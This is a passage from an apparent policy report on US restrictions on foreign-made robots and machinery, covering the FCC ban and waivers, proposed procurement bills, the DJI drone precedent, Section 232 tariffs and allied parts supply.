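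The FCC agreed two days later and granted a one-year waiver because the ban might otherwise have interrupted the chipmaking Intel does in America for its customers, as Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) reports. The waiver lets Intel use, service and modify specified vehicles at its American plants, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026).

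Wiley Rein's lawyers describe the waiver as the first to allow hardware changes to a robot that the FCC had authorised before the ban. Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports that the agency had already granted similar waivers for foreign-made routers, first to AT&T and then, for a year, to members of the cable industry's trade association. The lawyers expect more waivers while the FCC works on permanent rules for older equipment.

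The case shows how a ban on foreign robots can hold back the manufacturing that the robots are supposed to bring home. A rule meant to secure American production threatened one of the country's most important factories within three months. The FCC corrected the problem quickly, so the harm to Intel was probably small. But the FCC's stated reason for doing so was the supply of American-made chips, and a maker of car parts or furniture that used the same foreign carts could not make that argument. Some small manufacturers also would not know that they needed a waiver, or could not pay lawyers to get one.

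Intel's waiver expires in October 2027 and covers only specified vehicles that the company already has permission to use. If Intel wants a newer foreign model for its next plant, the vehicle's maker has to obtain the Conditional Approval, because customers cannot apply for it themselves. Intel's production plans could then depend on whether a foreign cart supplier is willing to build a factory in America.

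### Effects on American makers

The ban protects American robot companies from new foreign models, but their own robots must also pass the Buy American test. 1X is in a strong position because it makes so many of NEO's parts itself in California. Tesla's position is weaker because Optimus would probably count as foreign-produced if it uses complete actuators from Chinese suppliers, even when Tesla assembles it in Fremont. The humanoids that Jabil makes for Apptronik in Mexico fail regardless of their parts, since the test's first condition is that robots must be made in the United States.

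Boston Dynamics publicly supported the ban. *What They Are Saying* (2026), the FCC's collection of statements from supporters, quotes the company's head of policy, Brendan Schulman, calling the ban bold leadership. Yet the company is developing actuators for its robots with South Korea's Hyundai Mobis. If Mobis makes them in South Korea, a new version of Atlas is likely to fail the test. Boston Dynamics may expect Mobis to make them in the United States, or it may be counting on a Conditional Approval, which should be easier to get because its Korean parent plans to build a large robot factory in North America.

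Evan Beard, who runs Standard Bots, called the ban one of the strongest technology-security actions in modern American history. His company mainly makes industrial arms, and the ban exempts foreign arms that are fixed in place, so it does little for his current products. It could help if the company moves into mobile robots.

The ban protects American companies less in the short run than it seems to, because Chinese models that the FCC had authorised by July can stay on sale at their old prices. American companies will benefit as those models age. In the meantime, American companies that use Chinese actuators have to find new suppliers before they launch their next robot. IDC forecasts that the curbs could reduce American humanoid revenue by 58%, but the shipment counts for the first half of 2026 stop a month before the ban, so they can't show its effect. The best evidence of a change in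 behaviour so far is RoboStore's move from distributing Unitree's robots to planning its own.

Another FCC proposal, if adopted, could hurt research more than sales. According to K&L Gates, companies can now import up to 4,000 unauthorised robots of a foreign model for research and development, and in July the agency proposed cutting that to 40. That would be enough for a laboratory testing one design, but too few for a company that builds early versions abroad and wants to try several hundred in American warehouses before investing in a factory.

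### Effects on allied and Chinese makers

The ban is hard on small companies from allied countries. ANYbotics of Switzerland can keep selling robot dogs that the FCC has already authorised, but to sell a new model it would need either the Pentagon's approval or an American factory that uses mostly American parts. If that factory cost $20 million and the company expected to sell 500 robots in the United States over the factory's life, the building and machines alone would add $40,000 to the cost of each robot. The company might reasonably give up on the American market, and American buyers would lose a supplier that poses no risk under Chinese law.

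The ban also affects parts makers in allied countries, even though it does not cover parts. Taiwanese companies that now offer complete actuator modules to American customers can sell as many as they like, but a humanoid that relies on modules made in Taiwan would normally fall under the ban because they are foreign components. American robot makers that switched from Chinese to Taiwanese actuators would depend less on China but still lose access to their own market. The rule therefore pushes Taiwanese and Japanese suppliers to build factories in the United States, which would help reshoring if robot makers order enough to keep the factories busy.

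The FCC may soften the rule. The agency narrowed its earlier ban on drones within weeks and later narrowed its ban on power inverters, according to Morrison Foerster, which expects changes to the robot entry as well. Counting parts from allies would be the most useful change for companies that want to avoid China.

Chinese makers can no longer bring new models to the United States, and they are unlikely to get a Conditional Approval. Their immediate losses are modest because their current models remain on sale. Chinese parts suppliers also keep some of their American business, because a humanoid with $58,000 of American actuators can contain up to about $31,000 of foreign parts and still pass, or about $19,000 from 2029.

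A Chinese company that tried to avoid the ban by building its robots in Ohio would need to buy American-made actuators or make its own there. From 29 December 2026, it would probably also need a licence from the Chinese government to send much of the necessary know-how abroad.

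## Government purchasing bans and the precedent of drones

The July 2026 ban on new foreign-made robots does not apply to federal purchases, so the federal government needs other rules to keep Chinese robots out of its agencies. The only such rule in force that is aimed at robot makers appears to be the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has included Unitree since June 2026. Congress has been considering wider bans.

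| Measure | Whom it binds | What it does | Main exceptions | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese military company list | The Pentagon | Bars contracts with Unitree and, from 30 June 2027, buying its products through others | Components, waivers | In force |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal agencies and users of federal money | Bars buying or operating ground robots from companies tied to adversaries | Mainly security research and testing | Proposed |
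| Section 163 of the House defence bill | The Pentagon | Bars obtaining humanoids that adversaries make or control | Isolated testing, ordinary parts | Passed by the House only |
| GUARD Act review | Security agencies | Starts a review that could lead to a nationwide ban | Robots from allies | Partly in the House defence bill |

### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, introduced the American Security Robotics Act on 26 March 2026. It covers humanoids, patrol robots, remote surveillance vehicles and other mobile robots. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), which appears to have the same text, also covers a robot's payload and any separate device used to control it.

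According to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*, the act would extend the ban on these robots beyond federal agencies to anyone spending money from federal contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. A university could still buy a Unitree robot dog with its own money, but not with a federal research grant. Police departments that rely on federal grants for equipment would face the same limit. The ban would probably affect American laboratories more than the agencies, because the laboratories have come to depend on cheap Chinese quadrupeds.

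FDD's *As Chinese Robotics Industry Surges, Senate Considers Limited Federal Procurement Ban* (2026) supports the act as a first step. According to The Robot Report, an earlier Senate bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, covered only humanoids with built-in AI. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the 2026 act as a separate bill.

People use the name "GUARD Act" for two texts. John Moolenaar's bill of June 2026 is the Guarding the U.S. Against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act. It would require security agencies to review humanoid and quadruped robots from adversary countries, and the FCC would add those that pose an unacceptable risk to its Covered List. The version Moolenaar offered for the defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives the agencies a year for the review and excludes allied countries.

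The law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch instead uses the name for Section 163 of the House defence bill, which it calls the Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act. That section limits only what the Pentagon can buy. It seems to have begun as Representative Lance Gooden's amendment in the House Armed Services Committee's *Chairman's Mark En Bloc #1* (2026).

The House bill includes parts of both. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), the bill contains Moolenaar's requirement that the Pentagon start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. The FCC's ban overtook much of this six days after the House vote. A law would still be harder for a later administration to reverse than an agency's finding, and this bill would exempt allies.

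### What Section 163 would and would not stop

Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, reproduces the committee's version of Section 163. The Pentagon could not buy, lease or otherwise obtain a humanoid if any of these applied:

- A company from an adversary country made or developed it.
- It uses software, AI models, updates or cloud services from such a company.
- Such a company can access, maintain or update it remotely, or controls where its data goes.

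The definition of an adversary company includes foreign subsidiaries, so a German robot maker with a Chinese owner, such as KUKA, would count. The section is therefore better suited to the hacking threat than the FCC's rule, which is based on where a robot was built. It also lets the Pentagon buy a humanoid made in Japan or South Korea.

The Pentagon could waive the ban for research, security testing or counterintelligence, as long as the robot was physically isolated and stayed off operational networks. It would have to tell Congress within 30 days of issuing the waiver. The exception is sensible because the military would struggle to find flaws in Chinese robots without having some to test.

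Chen writes in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that the Pentagon could not operate Chinese humanoid robots either. The title of the bill's section mentions "use", but the committee's text prohibits only obtaining the robots, under contracts signed after the bill becomes law, so a base that already owned one could apparently keep it.

The section's definition of a humanoid is also odd for a military rule. It covers only commercially available machines, and they must have arms capable of dexterous work. The arms requirement excludes ordinary robot dogs, although most of the armed Chinese robots that worry Congress are robot dogs.

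Ordinary commercial parts would not disqualify a robot, provided they were not designed specifically for humanoids and gave no adversary remote access or control. Chinese magnets and standard bearings would therefore pass. The status of Chinese actuators made for humanoids is less certain. The ban's three conditions do not mention foreign mechanical parts, so an American humanoid with these actuators would probably be legal, but a cautious contracting officer could cite the exception's wording as a reason to refuse it.

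Cleary expects the section to have limited practical effect, given the restrictions the Pentagon already has. It also still has to become law. The House passed the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, which was also why Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version eight days earlier (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*).

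*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), published in mid-October, compares the House bill with a text that only a Senate committee had approved. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise between the two texts. Congress usually settles the defence bill in December, and negotiators often drop provisions that only one chamber has passed.

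### What the military-company list does

The Pentagon keeps its list of Chinese military companies under a 2021 defence law. A company can be listed for contributing to China's military industry even if the army does not own it. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also cannot buy their products through someone else. This one-year delay matters for robots because a military unit would normally buy a Unitree robot dog from an American dealer.

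The law exempts components, so it would still allow the Army to buy an American robot that contained a Unitree motor. The Pentagon can also grant waivers.

Outside the Pentagon, the listing mainly affects Unitree's reputation, since banks, investors and large customers may avoid a company that the US government links to the Chinese military. The listing does not stop private companies, universities or city police forces from buying Unitree's robots. It also does not freeze Unitree's money or, by itself, cut off its supply of American chips.

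Being on the Pentagon's list has little effect by itself. The Pentagon listed the Chinese drone maker DJI in October 2022, and DJI still dominated the American market for the next three years. DJI sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge upheld the listing, partly because DJI's technology has substantial military uses. The judge rejected several of the Pentagon's claims, including that the Communist Party controlled the company. Unitree would probably have difficulty winning a similar case, because videos show its robots carrying rifles.

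### Could military orders build a robot industry?

A purchasing ban removes a competitor but does not create orders. A military buyer can create them, and it can pay more than a warehouse would because it values a secure supply. If the Pentagon promised to buy a set number of American robots for several years, parts suppliers could borrow against those orders to build production lines. Costs would then fall as producers gained experience, until civilian buyers became interested.

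This worked for integrated circuits. In 1962 the US government bought essentially all of the American output, at an average of about $50 per chip. By 1968 the price was close to $2 and the military share of sales had fallen below 40%. The early orders mattered because computer makers were ready to buy as soon as chips became cheap enough.

The military already pays high prices for ground robots. In 2019 the Army gave the American company FLIR a contract worth up to $109 million for more than 350 heavy bomb-disposal robots. That is roughly $300,000 each, though the total probably included spares and support.

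The quantities are small, however. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2026 included about $210 million for autonomous ground vehicles, against $9.4 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. Most of the $210 million was for vehicles that look nothing like a humanoid. If all of it were spent on humanoids at $100,000 each, it would buy 2,100, more than the leading American makers shipped in 2025. Military spending on humanoids is mainly for research. The San Francisco start-up Foundation has reported contracts worth $24 million with the Army, Navy and Air Force for its Phantom robot.

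The learning curve gives a way to test how large the orders would have to be. At a 15% fall in cost per doubling, a company that had built 150 robots would match today's Chinese price for actuators after about 9,400. The extra cost along the way is the sum of the remaining gaps:

Extra cost = Σ [C(n) − $22,000], for n from 151 to about 9,400

C(n) starts at about $58,000 and falls to $22,000, so the sum is roughly $55 million, a trivial amount for the Pentagon. But buying all 9,250 robots at $100,000 each would cost $925 million, over four times the ground-vehicle request, and the military has no obvious use for so many. If Chinese prices also kept falling as in the earlier projection, the company would have to build about 700,000 robots, more than any army would buy.

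Military orders could therefore support one or two American companies through their first few thousand robots, but after that the companies would need civilian customers. Steady orders would help more than a single large one. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes this point about defence production in general, arguing that progress depends on "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases". It lists drones among its priorities.

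### From an Army order to a national ban on drones

Drones are the nearest case in which the United States has tried all of this. The restrictions on DJI took more than eight years to reach ordinary buyers:

- **August 2017:** the Army tells its units to stop using DJI drones because of security flaws.
- **December 2019:** Congress bars the Pentagon from buying or operating Chinese drones, or drones with certain Chinese electronics.
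- **August 2020:** the Pentagon publishes its first list of approved small drones, called Blue UAS, with five models.
- **December 2020:** the Commerce Department restricts exports of American technology to DJI.
- **December 2023:** the American Security Drone Act extends the purchasing ban to all federal agencies and, two years later, to federal money that states and cities spend.
- **December 2024:** Congress orders a security review of DJI and its Chinese rival Autel within a year, with automatic listing by the FCC if no agency completes it.
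- **22 December 2025:** the FCC adds all new foreign-made drones and their critical components to the Covered List, whatever country they come from.

The first exemptions came 16 days later, in January 2026, when the Pentagon exempted drones on its Blue UAS list and those that pass the Buy American test. The list, originally a guide for military buyers, thus became a way into the civilian market. The exemptions were due to end in January 2027, but in July the FCC (2026) extended them by a year. By then it had also exempted toy drones.

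The FCC's July notice lists 15 drone companies with Conditional Approvals, and DJI and Autel are not among them. Several are European, including Austria's Air6, Switzerland's Verity and Hungary's ABZ Innovation. The approvals were to expire at the end of 2026, but now last as long as each company keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States. That makes it easier to justify building a factory, which takes longer than a year to pay for itself.

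Some rules may still get tighter. *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the FCC is asking whether to ban imports and sales of foreign military-grade drones for non-government use.

### What drone users paid

The Interior Department, which uses drones to map land and fight wildfires, was one of the first civilian agencies to lose access to Chinese models. It grounded most of its fleet of about 800 in January 2020. According to a later internal memo, the first approved drones cost 8 to 14 times as much as the ones the department had been buying and met only about a fifth of its needs. The approved models were designed for military reconnaissance, so some of that gap came from their poor fit with the department's work rather than from American manufacturing costs.

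The price gap has since narrowed but is still large. Skydio, the best-known American maker, sells its X10 with a thermal camera for around $15,000 or more, while a smaller DJI drone with a thermal camera has sold for about $5,500. The X10 is more capable in some ways, particularly at flying itself around obstacles, so the almost threefold difference in price overstates the premium for the same capabilities.

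Florida is the clearest test of how these bans affect police. The state made public agencies stop using DJI drones in 2023 and set aside $25 million to help replace them. An Orlando police sergeant told state senators that drones from the approved list had failed five times in a year and a half, while the department's DJI drones had not failed in five years. One department's experience is weak evidence about overall reliability, but such complaints were common, and police searching for missing people can't wait for a better model.

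Farmers had fewer alternatives. DJI made about 80% of the crop-spraying drones in the United States, by common industry estimates, and Skydio does not make these large machines, which carry heavy tanks. At least three of the companies with Conditional Approvals, ABZ, Ceres Air and Elevon, make agricultural drones, so the Pentagon is now deciding which crop sprayers American farmers can buy.

The 2025 ban will take time to have its full effect on prices because dealers can still sell DJI models that the FCC had already authorised. Hobbyists were losing choice before the ban took effect. DJI did not officially launch its Mavic 4 Pro in the United States in May 2025, when the company was facing tariffs and customs delays.

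### Skydio and its Chinese batteries

Purchasing bans on Chinese drones gave Skydio government customers but did not make it competitive with DJI in the much larger consumer market. Skydio had seemed the company most likely to benefit from the restrictions on DJI. It was on the first Blue UAS list and sells to the military and to hundreds of police departments. But it stopped selling to consumers in August 2023, almost four years after Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Chinese drones.

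In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio after the company sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. The sanctions cut off Skydio's only battery supplier, which manufactured in China. Skydio limited customers to one battery per drone and said it did not expect new suppliers until the following spring. A drone flies for well under an hour on a charge, so a police team with one battery per drone spends much of its time waiting for batteries to recharge.

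The American rules had not prevented this. The 2019 law covered flight controllers, radios, cameras, ground control equipment and software, which someone might use to steal data or take control of a drone. It did not cover batteries or motors, because they can't be used for spying. Skydio could therefore comply with the law and still depend on a single Chinese source for a part its drones needed to fly.

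Section 163 would repeat this mistake for humanoids, since it targets software and remote access but allows ordinary parts. The FCC's test for robots counts those parts, but only by cost, so a cheap part with a single supplier barely affects the result. The Skydio case is a reason to require anyone selling robots to the military to have a second source, or several months of stock, for each part that China could withhold. Current measures don't require this.

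### What finally raised American output

Years of purchasing bans produced only a modest American drone industry. By most estimates it made no more than about 100,000 small drones a year in the mid-2020s, when Ukraine was making millions. The Pentagon then turned to large orders. Its Drone Dominance plan of December 2025 budgeted about $1.1 billion for small attack drones over four rounds. The first round was to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies at around $5,000 per drone, and the last was to buy 150,000 from five companies at around $2,300 per drone.

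If total orders reach about 340,000, as planned, output will double roughly three and a half times after the first round, so the Pentagon is counting on costs to fall by about 20% per doubling, faster than the 15% assumed above for robot actuators. The prices are only targets, and single-use attack drones are far simpler than a humanoid or a police drone. But unlike the earlier bans, the plan gives suppliers a known number of orders and a price they must reach to keep getting them.

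These orders could do more to expand the manufacturing of robot parts than the Pentagon's robot purchases will. If each drone has four rotors, the last round alone would need 600,000 motors, about as many as the body actuators in 21,000 humanoids. Drone motors are smaller and have no gears, so they could not go directly into a robot's knee. But both kinds of motor need magnets, copper windings and drive electronics, and factories that make these for drones could later make them for robots.

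### Where robots differ

Chinese robots are much less established in the United States than Chinese drones were. Robbins told Congress in July that one Chinese company, DJI, accounted for 96% of the drones detected in American airspace by the time national security restrictions arrived. That figure counts detections rather than sales, and it may be too high because some common detection equipment was built to read DJI's signals. Estimates of DJI's market share usually run from 70% to 90%. Hardly any American police force or farm depends on a Chinese humanoid today, so an early ban would burden existing users far less.

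With drones, the government restricted its own purchases first and took more than eight years to extend the restrictions to private buyers, which gave companies time to develop alternatives, though many were poor. With robots, it banned new models for private buyers first, only four months after Cotton and Schumer proposed a federal purchasing ban. American robot makers have had less warning, and they have no equivalent of the Blue UAS list to show which designs the government will accept.

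Weaker demand is the biggest disadvantage robots have compared with drones. An army at war uses up thousands of drones and must keep replacing them, whereas a bomb-disposal robot can last for years. Drones were also already useful to police, farmers and film-makers when the restrictions began, so American makers that improved their products had customers to sell to. Humanoid robots have few such customers so far. The drone precedent therefore gives some support for acting before Chinese robots become common, but little reason to expect that a ban will build an American industry without large, repeated orders.

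## Tariffs, and supply from allied countries

The ban on new mobile robots does not cover the fixed arms that do most of the robot work in American factories, or the machine tools that cut gears, screws and bearings. The Trump administration is considering tariffs on these. On 28 October 2026 the president accepted a finding that imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he set no tariff and told his officials to negotiate with trading partners first. Most of the imported robots come from Japan, Germany and South Korea, so the tariff decision is largely about how far the United States should rely on its allies.

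### How a Section 232 case runs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 sets out a procedure with deadlines:

1. **Investigation.** The Commerce Department opens a case, either on its own initiative or at someone's request, and consults the Pentagon. It has 270 days to report to the president.
2. **Decision.** If the department finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do.
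3. **Remedy.** He can impose tariffs or quotas, or seek agreements with exporting countries. If he seeks agreements and has none after 180 days, or if an agreement doesn't work, he can turn to other measures.

The Commerce Department asks how much of the product the country needs, how much domestic companies can make, and whether imports come from only a few suppliers or countries, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Initiates Section 232 Investigation of Imports of Robotics*. Section 232 also treats the country's economic welfare as part of its security. The department can therefore find a threat mainly because domestic production is too small, even if all the foreign suppliers are friendly.

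### A finding without a tariff

The Commerce Department opened the robot investigation on 2 September 2025 but did not announce it for more than three weeks, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Comments Sought in US Section 232 Investigation of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2025). Companies had until 17 October to comment. Besides robots, the investigation covers computer-controlled machining centres, lathes, grinders, presses, and jigs and fixtures that hold workpieces in place, according to *Share Your Input* (2025) from AMT, the machine tool makers' association. It also includes parts, which the FCC's ban does not cover.

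The 270-day deadline for the report passed on 30 May 2026. According to the opening of the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), the report was delivered within the previous 90 days, so it was at least two months late.

In the proclamation, Trump argues that the United States needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, and that American companies make too few of them. *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proclamation cites security flaws in components from "certain foreign entities" but names neither the entities nor the countries for the talks. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, must report on their progress within 180 days, by 26 April 2027. They don't have to reach a deal by then,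 but the law lets the president move on to other remedies at that point. The remedies he lists include tariffs, quotas, fees and a programme to encourage investment in American production.

The delay has several plausible explanations. The Chinese news site ifeng points out that it pushed any tariff past the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was voters' main concern. Critics had also warned that more expensive machines would work against the administration's manufacturing goals. According to the Taiwanese site Yam News, this was the third time in about three months that Trump had chosen talks after a Section 232 finding, following earlier findings on commercial aircraft and wind turbines.

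A tariff could still follow. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs, and ifeng reports that the administration has since relied more on laws such as Section 232, which give tariffs a firmer legal basis. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis, quoted by Yam News, says the proclamation shows the direction of policy but should not be read as a robot tariff today.

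Importers already pay a duty on many machines because of an older Section 232 case on metals. Since April 2026, the duty has been 50% on products made of steel, aluminium or copper, 25% on products made mostly from them, and temporarily 15% on a group of fixed industrial machines, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. In June, Trump also cut the rates on some mobile industrial equipment (International Trade Insights, 2026). These reductions suggest that the administration partly accepts the argument against taxing machinery that American manufacturers made at length to the Commerce Department.

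### What companies and researchers told the investigation

The National Association of Manufacturers (2025), the main lobby for American factories, argued that domestic companies could not replace the imports. It estimated that American machinery makers run at about 80% of capacity and could meet only 55% of domestic demand at full capacity.

That estimate is rough. It covers all kinds of machinery, including farm and construction equipment, and the association's letter gives three different totals for machinery imports, from $257 billion to about $500 billion a year. But running every plant at full capacity would add only about $105 billion of output, less than half of even the lowest import figure. The association is right that new capacity would take years to build.

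The association reports that over 80% of robots sold in the United States are imported. Japan, Germany and South Korea supply almost 65% of robot imports by value. China supplies about 4%, or roughly $30 million, which implies that all robot imports total only about $700 million. A 25% duty would therefore raise at most $175 million a year and would fall almost entirely on imports from friendly countries.

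The association gave examples of machines that American factories can't buy at home:

- Aluminium producers need extrusion presses built from very large forged parts, which come from Germany and Italy.
- Paper mills buy machines costing tens of millions of dollars each, mainly from Europe.
- Underground hard-rock mines use remotely operated equipment that only Nordic countries make.

The mining example is awkward for the government, which also wants more domestic mining of critical minerals.

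The Business Roundtable, which represents the heads of large companies, asked for a delay before any tariff, noting that specialised machines can take six months or more to arrive. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025) said that US robot makers need parts that nobody makes in the country, many of which come from Japan and the European Union. CSET warned that forecasts of robot demand are speculative, which makes it hard to say how much American capacity would be enough.

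Most of these groups speak for companies that buy or import machines, so their opposition is unsurprising. The case for a tariff is that American machine makers will not invest while foreign rivals undercut them. A lasting tariff would bring them more orders, letting them spread the cost of new production lines over more machines. The association accepts that China subsidises its robot industry unfairly, but it prefers measures aimed at China and agreements with allies to drop machinery tariffs on both sides. Such agreements would also help American exporters, because countries without a free trade agreement with the United States charge an average tariff of about 6% on machinery, while the American rate is under 1.5%.

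### Why a tariff on machines is different

A tariff on washing machines raises their price and helps companies that make them in America. But those companies are hurt by a tariff on the presses that stamp the machines' steel panels, because it raises their costs while rivals in Mexico or South Korea can buy the same presses without the duty.

The industry that the duty would protect is also much smaller than the one that would pay, with sales only a little over 1% as large. American manufacturers shipped about $7.1 trillion of goods in 2024, and the country produced about $86 billion of the equipment in question, according to figures from the proclamation in EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026).

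Factories usually judge a machine by its payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the cost:

payback = total cost / saving per year

Suppose a small factory wants a robot cell, meaning a robot arm with its fixtures, safety fence and installation. The cell costs $100,000, of which the imported robot accounts for $50,000, and it saves $40,000 a year. If the seller passes on the full duty, the payback changes as follows:

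| Duty | Cost of the cell | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 2.5 years |
| 25% on the $50,000 robot | $112,500 | 2.8 years |
| 25% on the robot and on $20,000 of imported tooling | $117,500 | 2.9 years |

A duty on the robot alone delays the payback by nearly four months. Over ten years the factory would come out $287,500 ahead, compared with $300,000 without the duty, a small difference to an owner willing to wait. But many companies reject any project that takes longer than a fixed time to pay off. To meet a limit of 2.5 years, this cell would have to save $45,000 a year with the duty. The duty would therefore mostly stop marginal projects, which are probably more common in small factories that run a single shift.

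Buying an American robot wouldn't necessarily avoid the cost, because an American seller could raise its price once imports became dearer.

Evidence from 2025 suggests that moderate tariffs slow automation but don't stop it. American factories installed almost 38,500 industrial robots that year, 12% more than in 2024, even though importers were already paying Trump's earlier tariffs. Installations might have grown faster without those tariffs.

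### Would a tariff bring production home?

A tariff of the usual size would not close the price gap between Chinese robot parts and those made elsewhere. On Morgan Stanley's figures, a 25% duty would raise the price of a Chinese actuator set from $22,000 to $27,500, still less than half the $58,000 price elsewhere. Closing the gap would take a duty of about 164%. If the 25% duty also applied to allied parts, the price of a Japanese set would rise from $58,000 to $72,500, and the gap between Chinese and Japanese sets would grow from $36,000 to $45,000.

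A duty on Chinese parts alone would at least push buyers toward suppliers outside China. According to USTR's *Notice of Modification* (2024), earlier duties on Chinese goods reduced imports from China and increased imports from other countries, including allies. But a duty on China would make little difference for finished industrial arms, because few of them come from there.

Machine tools are a harder problem because other reshoring projects need them. Michelle Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the United States used $11.4 billion of machine tools in 2025 and imported $5.8 billion of them. American output would have to rise by 63% to cover net imports, or by 83% to replace every imported machine.

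American plants mostly build simpler mills and lathes, while the most precise machines tend to come from Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The average imported machining centre cost about $196,000 in 2024, roughly twice Sun's estimate for one from Haas, the largest North American builder. Sun could not confirm any American company that makes precision grinders or small gear grinders in volume. An American factory making robot reducers would probably have to import its gear grinders, so a tariff on them would make the factory more expensive to equip.

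American machine tool builders don't seem short of customers either. Orders rose 45% in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of demand from aircraft, power, munitions and ship makers. Sun thinks a lack of skilled people, castings and imported components is holding builders back. A tariff would bring them more orders but would not supply any of these, and it could make imported components more expensive. It might persuade owners that demand would last, which would help them justify training workers and building foundries, but only if they expected the tariff to outlast the current administration.

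The United States has negotiated over machine tool imports before. In the 1980s American builders asked for protection under Section 232, and in 1986 President Reagan decided to negotiate instead. Japan and Taiwan agreed to limit their exports for five years, while West Germany and Switzerland refused. Japanese companies expanded production in the United States in those years, and Okuma still builds machines in North Carolina. But the country imports half its machine tools today, so the limits did not restore American builders to their old position. This suggests that talks are more likely to bring in foreign-owned factories, much as TSMC's investment did for chips, than to revive American companies.

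FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan and the American company Teradyne Robotics have already announced investments to expand production in the United States. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the component maker Novanta, is more worried about parts such as sensors, actuators and precision gears, where he thinks American industry needs a lot of help.

### What the allies make, and how quickly they could make more

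Between them, the allies make nearly everything in a humanoid except enough magnets:

| Country | Main products for robots | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Reducers, motors, bearings, encoders, cameras, industrial arms, precise machine tools | Harmonic Drive Systems, Nabtesco, Nidec, Sumitomo Heavy Industries, NSK, Sony, FANUC, Yaskawa |
| Germany | Grippers, motors, bearings, screws, encoders, precise machine tools | SCHUNK, Schmalz, Festo, Bosch Rexroth, SEW-Eurodrive, Schaeffler, Heidenhain |
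| South Korea | Actuators, battery cells, memory chips | Hyundai Mobis, LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI, SK Hynix |
| Taiwan | AI chips, servers, actuator modules, simpler machine tools | TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron |

A robot maker's nationality can be misleading. CSET reports that FANUC, Yaskawa, Switzerland's ABB and Germany's KUKA together have about 75% of the world market for industrial robots. KUKA has a Chinese owner, so a tariff based on where a robot was built would treat its German-made arms as German, while a rule based on ownership would treat them as Chinese.

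Allied companies could easily supply American humanoid makers at today's volumes, even with reducers, which are among the hardest parts to make. The leading American makers shipped at most 1,500 humanoids in 2025, which would need 30,000 to 45,000 reducers at 20 to 30 per robot. Factories worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. With six or seven joints each, those robots needed roughly 3.3 million to 3.8 million reducers, so American humanoids would have added only about 1% to demand.

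But 100,000 humanoids a year would need 2 million to 3 million reducers, or between about half and nine-tenths of the number that went into all those industrial robots. Some of these would be cheaper types that more companies can make, but Japanese gear makers still could not meet the demand from spare capacity and would have to build new factories.

How quickly they could build them depends partly on the same machine tools. The National Association of Manufacturers says customers order most industrial machinery at least a year before delivery. A new reducer line would then need testing, and robot makers would have to qualify its gears, so two years from order to full production seems optimistic. Motors, bearings and battery cells should be quicker, since the allies already make them in large numbers for cars and other products.

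Money may be a bigger obstacle than engineering for allied suppliers. Like American suppliers, they lack large orders, and CSET adds that each robot company uses its own mix of parts, so a supplier can't count on selling one design to all of them. Japanese and German suppliers could expand without a technical breakthrough, but they probably won't until a buyer commits to hundreds of thousands of parts. Shutting them out of the American market gives them another reason to wait.

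### Should allied parts count as domestic?

The FCC's ban uses the general Buy American rules, which treat both Japanese and Chinese gears as foreign. The Pentagon's version of those rules would count Japanese gears toward domestic content, as Sidley notes.

The general rules exist to favour American workers. The Pentagon has its own version because it wants allies to buy American weapons and to be able to supply parts in return. Federal agencies can also set the general rules aside for many larger purchases, because trade agreements require them to treat goods from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union like American ones. The robot ban uses the strict definition but has no such exception.

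Adopting the Pentagon's version would help some allies more than others. Japan, Germany and Switzerland have defence purchasing agreements with the United States. South Korea was still negotiating one in 2025 and Taiwan had none, so actuators from Hyundai Mobis or a Taiwanese supplier might still count as foreign. A list written for robots would work better.

The best argument for counting allied parts is that the current test can favour Chinese ones. Suppose an American humanoid has $40,000 of American actuators, and the company can buy the rest of the parts for $18,000 from China or $25,000 from Japan. With the Chinese parts, the American share is 69% and the robot passes. With the Japanese parts, the share falls to 62% and the company can't sell it. The government justifies the rule partly by the risk that supplies will be cut off, yet the rule rewards the company for keeping its Chinese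 suppliers.

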